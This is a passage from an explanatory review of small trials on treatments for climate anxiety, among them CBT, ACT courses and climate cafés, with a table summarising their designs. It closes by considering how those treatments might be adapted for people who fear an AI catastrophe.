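This is some of the best evidence against assuming that empowering people will calm them. It doesn't isolate the effect of perceived influence, because the messages also gave the girls more to worry about, and capability is mostly knowledge and motivation. One girl said the programme "made me feel better" because she was doing her part. The girls answered the final questionnaire at the end of the four weeks, so their anxiety may have faded afterwards.

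Léger-Goodes and colleagues tried to encourage meaning-focused coping in 87 children aged 9 to 12 at a school in Quebec. Two classes had seven weekly sessions in which they made art and then discussed a philosophical theme, such as hope or responsibility. Two other classes were on a waiting list for comparison. Eco-anxiety fell in both groups during the study, and the sessions had no detectable effect on how the children coped.

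Four classes are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and one of the two classes that took part was about a year and a half older than the rest. Leeds Trinity University's *Children are at risk from increased eco anxiety* describes a more encouraging study, in which art and philosophy together appeared to protect children against rising eco-anxiety, though neither did alone. The Quebec result makes that protective effect hard to rely on.

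The University of California tested a longer course for students at eight campuses. *Effects of a Novel Psychosocial Climate Resilience Course on Climate Distress* (2025) describes ten weekly classes that drew on ACT and combined meditation, discussion and a group climate project. Of about 190 students who enrolled, 150 answered the first survey. By the end, students reported less climate distress, anxiety and stress. Depression also fell, but the drop was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and scores on the Climate Change Anxiety Scale did not change.

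The students became more confident that they could cope with strong feelings about the climate and could work with others on a local problem. There was no clear rise in their belief that collective action can affect government policy or that local changes can have global effects. If the course relieved distress, it may have done so without persuading students that they had much influence over the climate as a whole.

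But the course had no control group. Students may have signed up when they felt especially worried and recovered anyway, or felt better because term was ending. The improvements mostly lasted for five months among the roughly 70 students who answered again, but they may have been the ones who gained most.

An after-school programme by Eklöf and Klöckner, which Glessmer (2025) summarises, also lacked a control group. Its five sessions covered handling emotions, taking action and supporting one another. In interviews afterwards, participants said they found it easier to put their feelings into words and valued the connections they had made. Such feedback is useful for improving a programme, but it can't show that this one reduced participants' distress.

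### Climate cafés and peer groups

A climate café is an informal meeting where people discuss their feelings about climate change. Jess Pepper started the first series in 2015, taking the idea from "death cafés", where people talk about dying. Sessions usually last 90 minutes to three hours. The Good Grief Network offers a more structured, ten-step programme of peer support, which EHN's *Therapy groups for eco-distress are spreading globally* describes.

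De Jong, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Climate cafés as a space for navigating climate emotions*, searched for research on whether the cafés work. They found no academic study that met their criteria, so they relied on 41 items such as web pages, news articles and reports. Attendees said they felt less isolated, less anxious and more hopeful, but organisers who publish such comments have little reason to include those from people who were disappointed.

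Small evaluations have begun to appear. Student facilitators at Temple University in Philadelphia ran eight climate cafés for 60 people, and 51% of respondents felt their general anxiety had lessened, while 6% felt it had worsened (Yuen and Roseto, in *Reflections from Climate Café student facilitators Kai Yuen & Maggie Roseto*). *Evaluating University Climate Wellness Models* (Bryan-Carbonell and Merghani, 2025) reports a survey of 26 participants before and after similar student circles at York University in Toronto. Neither evaluation had a control group, and an evening with friendly people might temporarily reduce anyone's anxiety.

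The cafés also differ in whether they encourage action. De Jong and colleagues found 12 sources that described them as free of any push towards action, and 16 that said they should promote it. Researchers could randomly assign people to one kind or the other to test whether planning action adds any benefit to talking. The Open University is preparing to assess two kinds of session for students, one of them a climate café, but a larger study would come later.

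### How much the trials can show

Jarrett and colleagues found 15 studies of interventions up to August 2023, and only one had a comparison group. The more recent studies are better, but only three of those described below compared their programme with anything.

| Programme | People | Comparison | Last measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online CBT, Sweden | 60 adults | Waiting list | 8 weeks, then 1 year without a comparison | Less depression, stress and climate distress |
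| Messages and field trip, Ireland | 86 girls aged 15 to 16 | Usual lessons | 4 weeks | More capability and more eco-anxiety |
| Art and philosophy, Quebec | 87 children aged 9 to 12 | Waiting list | 1 week after the last session | No detectable effect |
| Resilience course, California | 150 students | None | 5 months after the course | Less climate distress, anxiety and stress |
| Climate cafés, Temple University | 60 people | None | After the cafés | About half felt less anxious |

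A stronger test is under way in a small trial of CliMACT, a programme for young people distressed about climate change. *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People* (Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the trial. According to the trial registry ISRCTN, the programme lasts six weeks and combines ACT exercises on a phone app with three sessions with a trained professional. Everyone in the trial can also use the usual mental-health services.

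ISRCTN's *Efficacy of CliMACT, a digital training for mental health promotion* registers a larger trial with a three-month follow-up. The stated hypothesis is that climate distress will be *higher* with the training than without it, presumably by mistake. The trial compares the training with usual care, which is more realistic than a waiting list but still won't separate the effect of the exercises from that of extra attention.

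### What carries over to fear of AI catastrophe

None of these trials treated fear of AI catastrophe, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested a treatment for it. Therapists who see patients with this fear have to draw on work on climate distress and general anxiety.

Some of the treatment for climate distress should also work well for distress about AI. Patients who lose sleep over AI have much the same problem as those who lose sleep over climate change. Whichever catastrophe they expect, they can limit the news, accept their fear without letting it dictate what they do, and return to neglected friends and hobbies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some of the researchers who ran the Swedish climate trial also tested tailored online CBT, and people who received it had less depression, anxiety and stress than people on a waiting list. The approach therefore seems able to help when the threat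 is real, though a pandemic also brings isolation and bereavement, which therapists already know how to treat.

Weighing the evidence may be more useful for distress about AI than for distress about climate change, at least for some patients. Greenberg was talking about people who had already studied the risk, but a teenager who has only watched one video claiming that AI will kill everyone within two years may be relieved to learn that experts disagree widely. The therapist can't promise that the optimists are right, and a patient who reads further may end up more worried, but a more accurate view is worth having for its own sake.

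Advice to take action is harder to apply to fear of AI. Someone worried about the climate can insulate a loft or join a local campaign, but a nurse or bus driver who fears AI has fewer obvious things to do. A treatment that relied on action could leave such a person feeling more helpless or, as in the Irish trial, more anxious. Meaning-focused coping requires less of them, if they can find someone they trust who is working on the problem.

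How therapists deliver the treatment might matter too. Some of the Swedish patients missed having a person to talk to, and someone who is afraid of AI may be even less happy to get help from an app, especially if AI writes the messages.

A first trial could compare an adapted version of ClimateCope with the same amount of ordinary CBT. The researchers would need to measure participants' distress, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and whether they kept up any work to prevent one. If only distress fell, the treatment would have made the fear easier to live with without persuading people that the danger was smaller.
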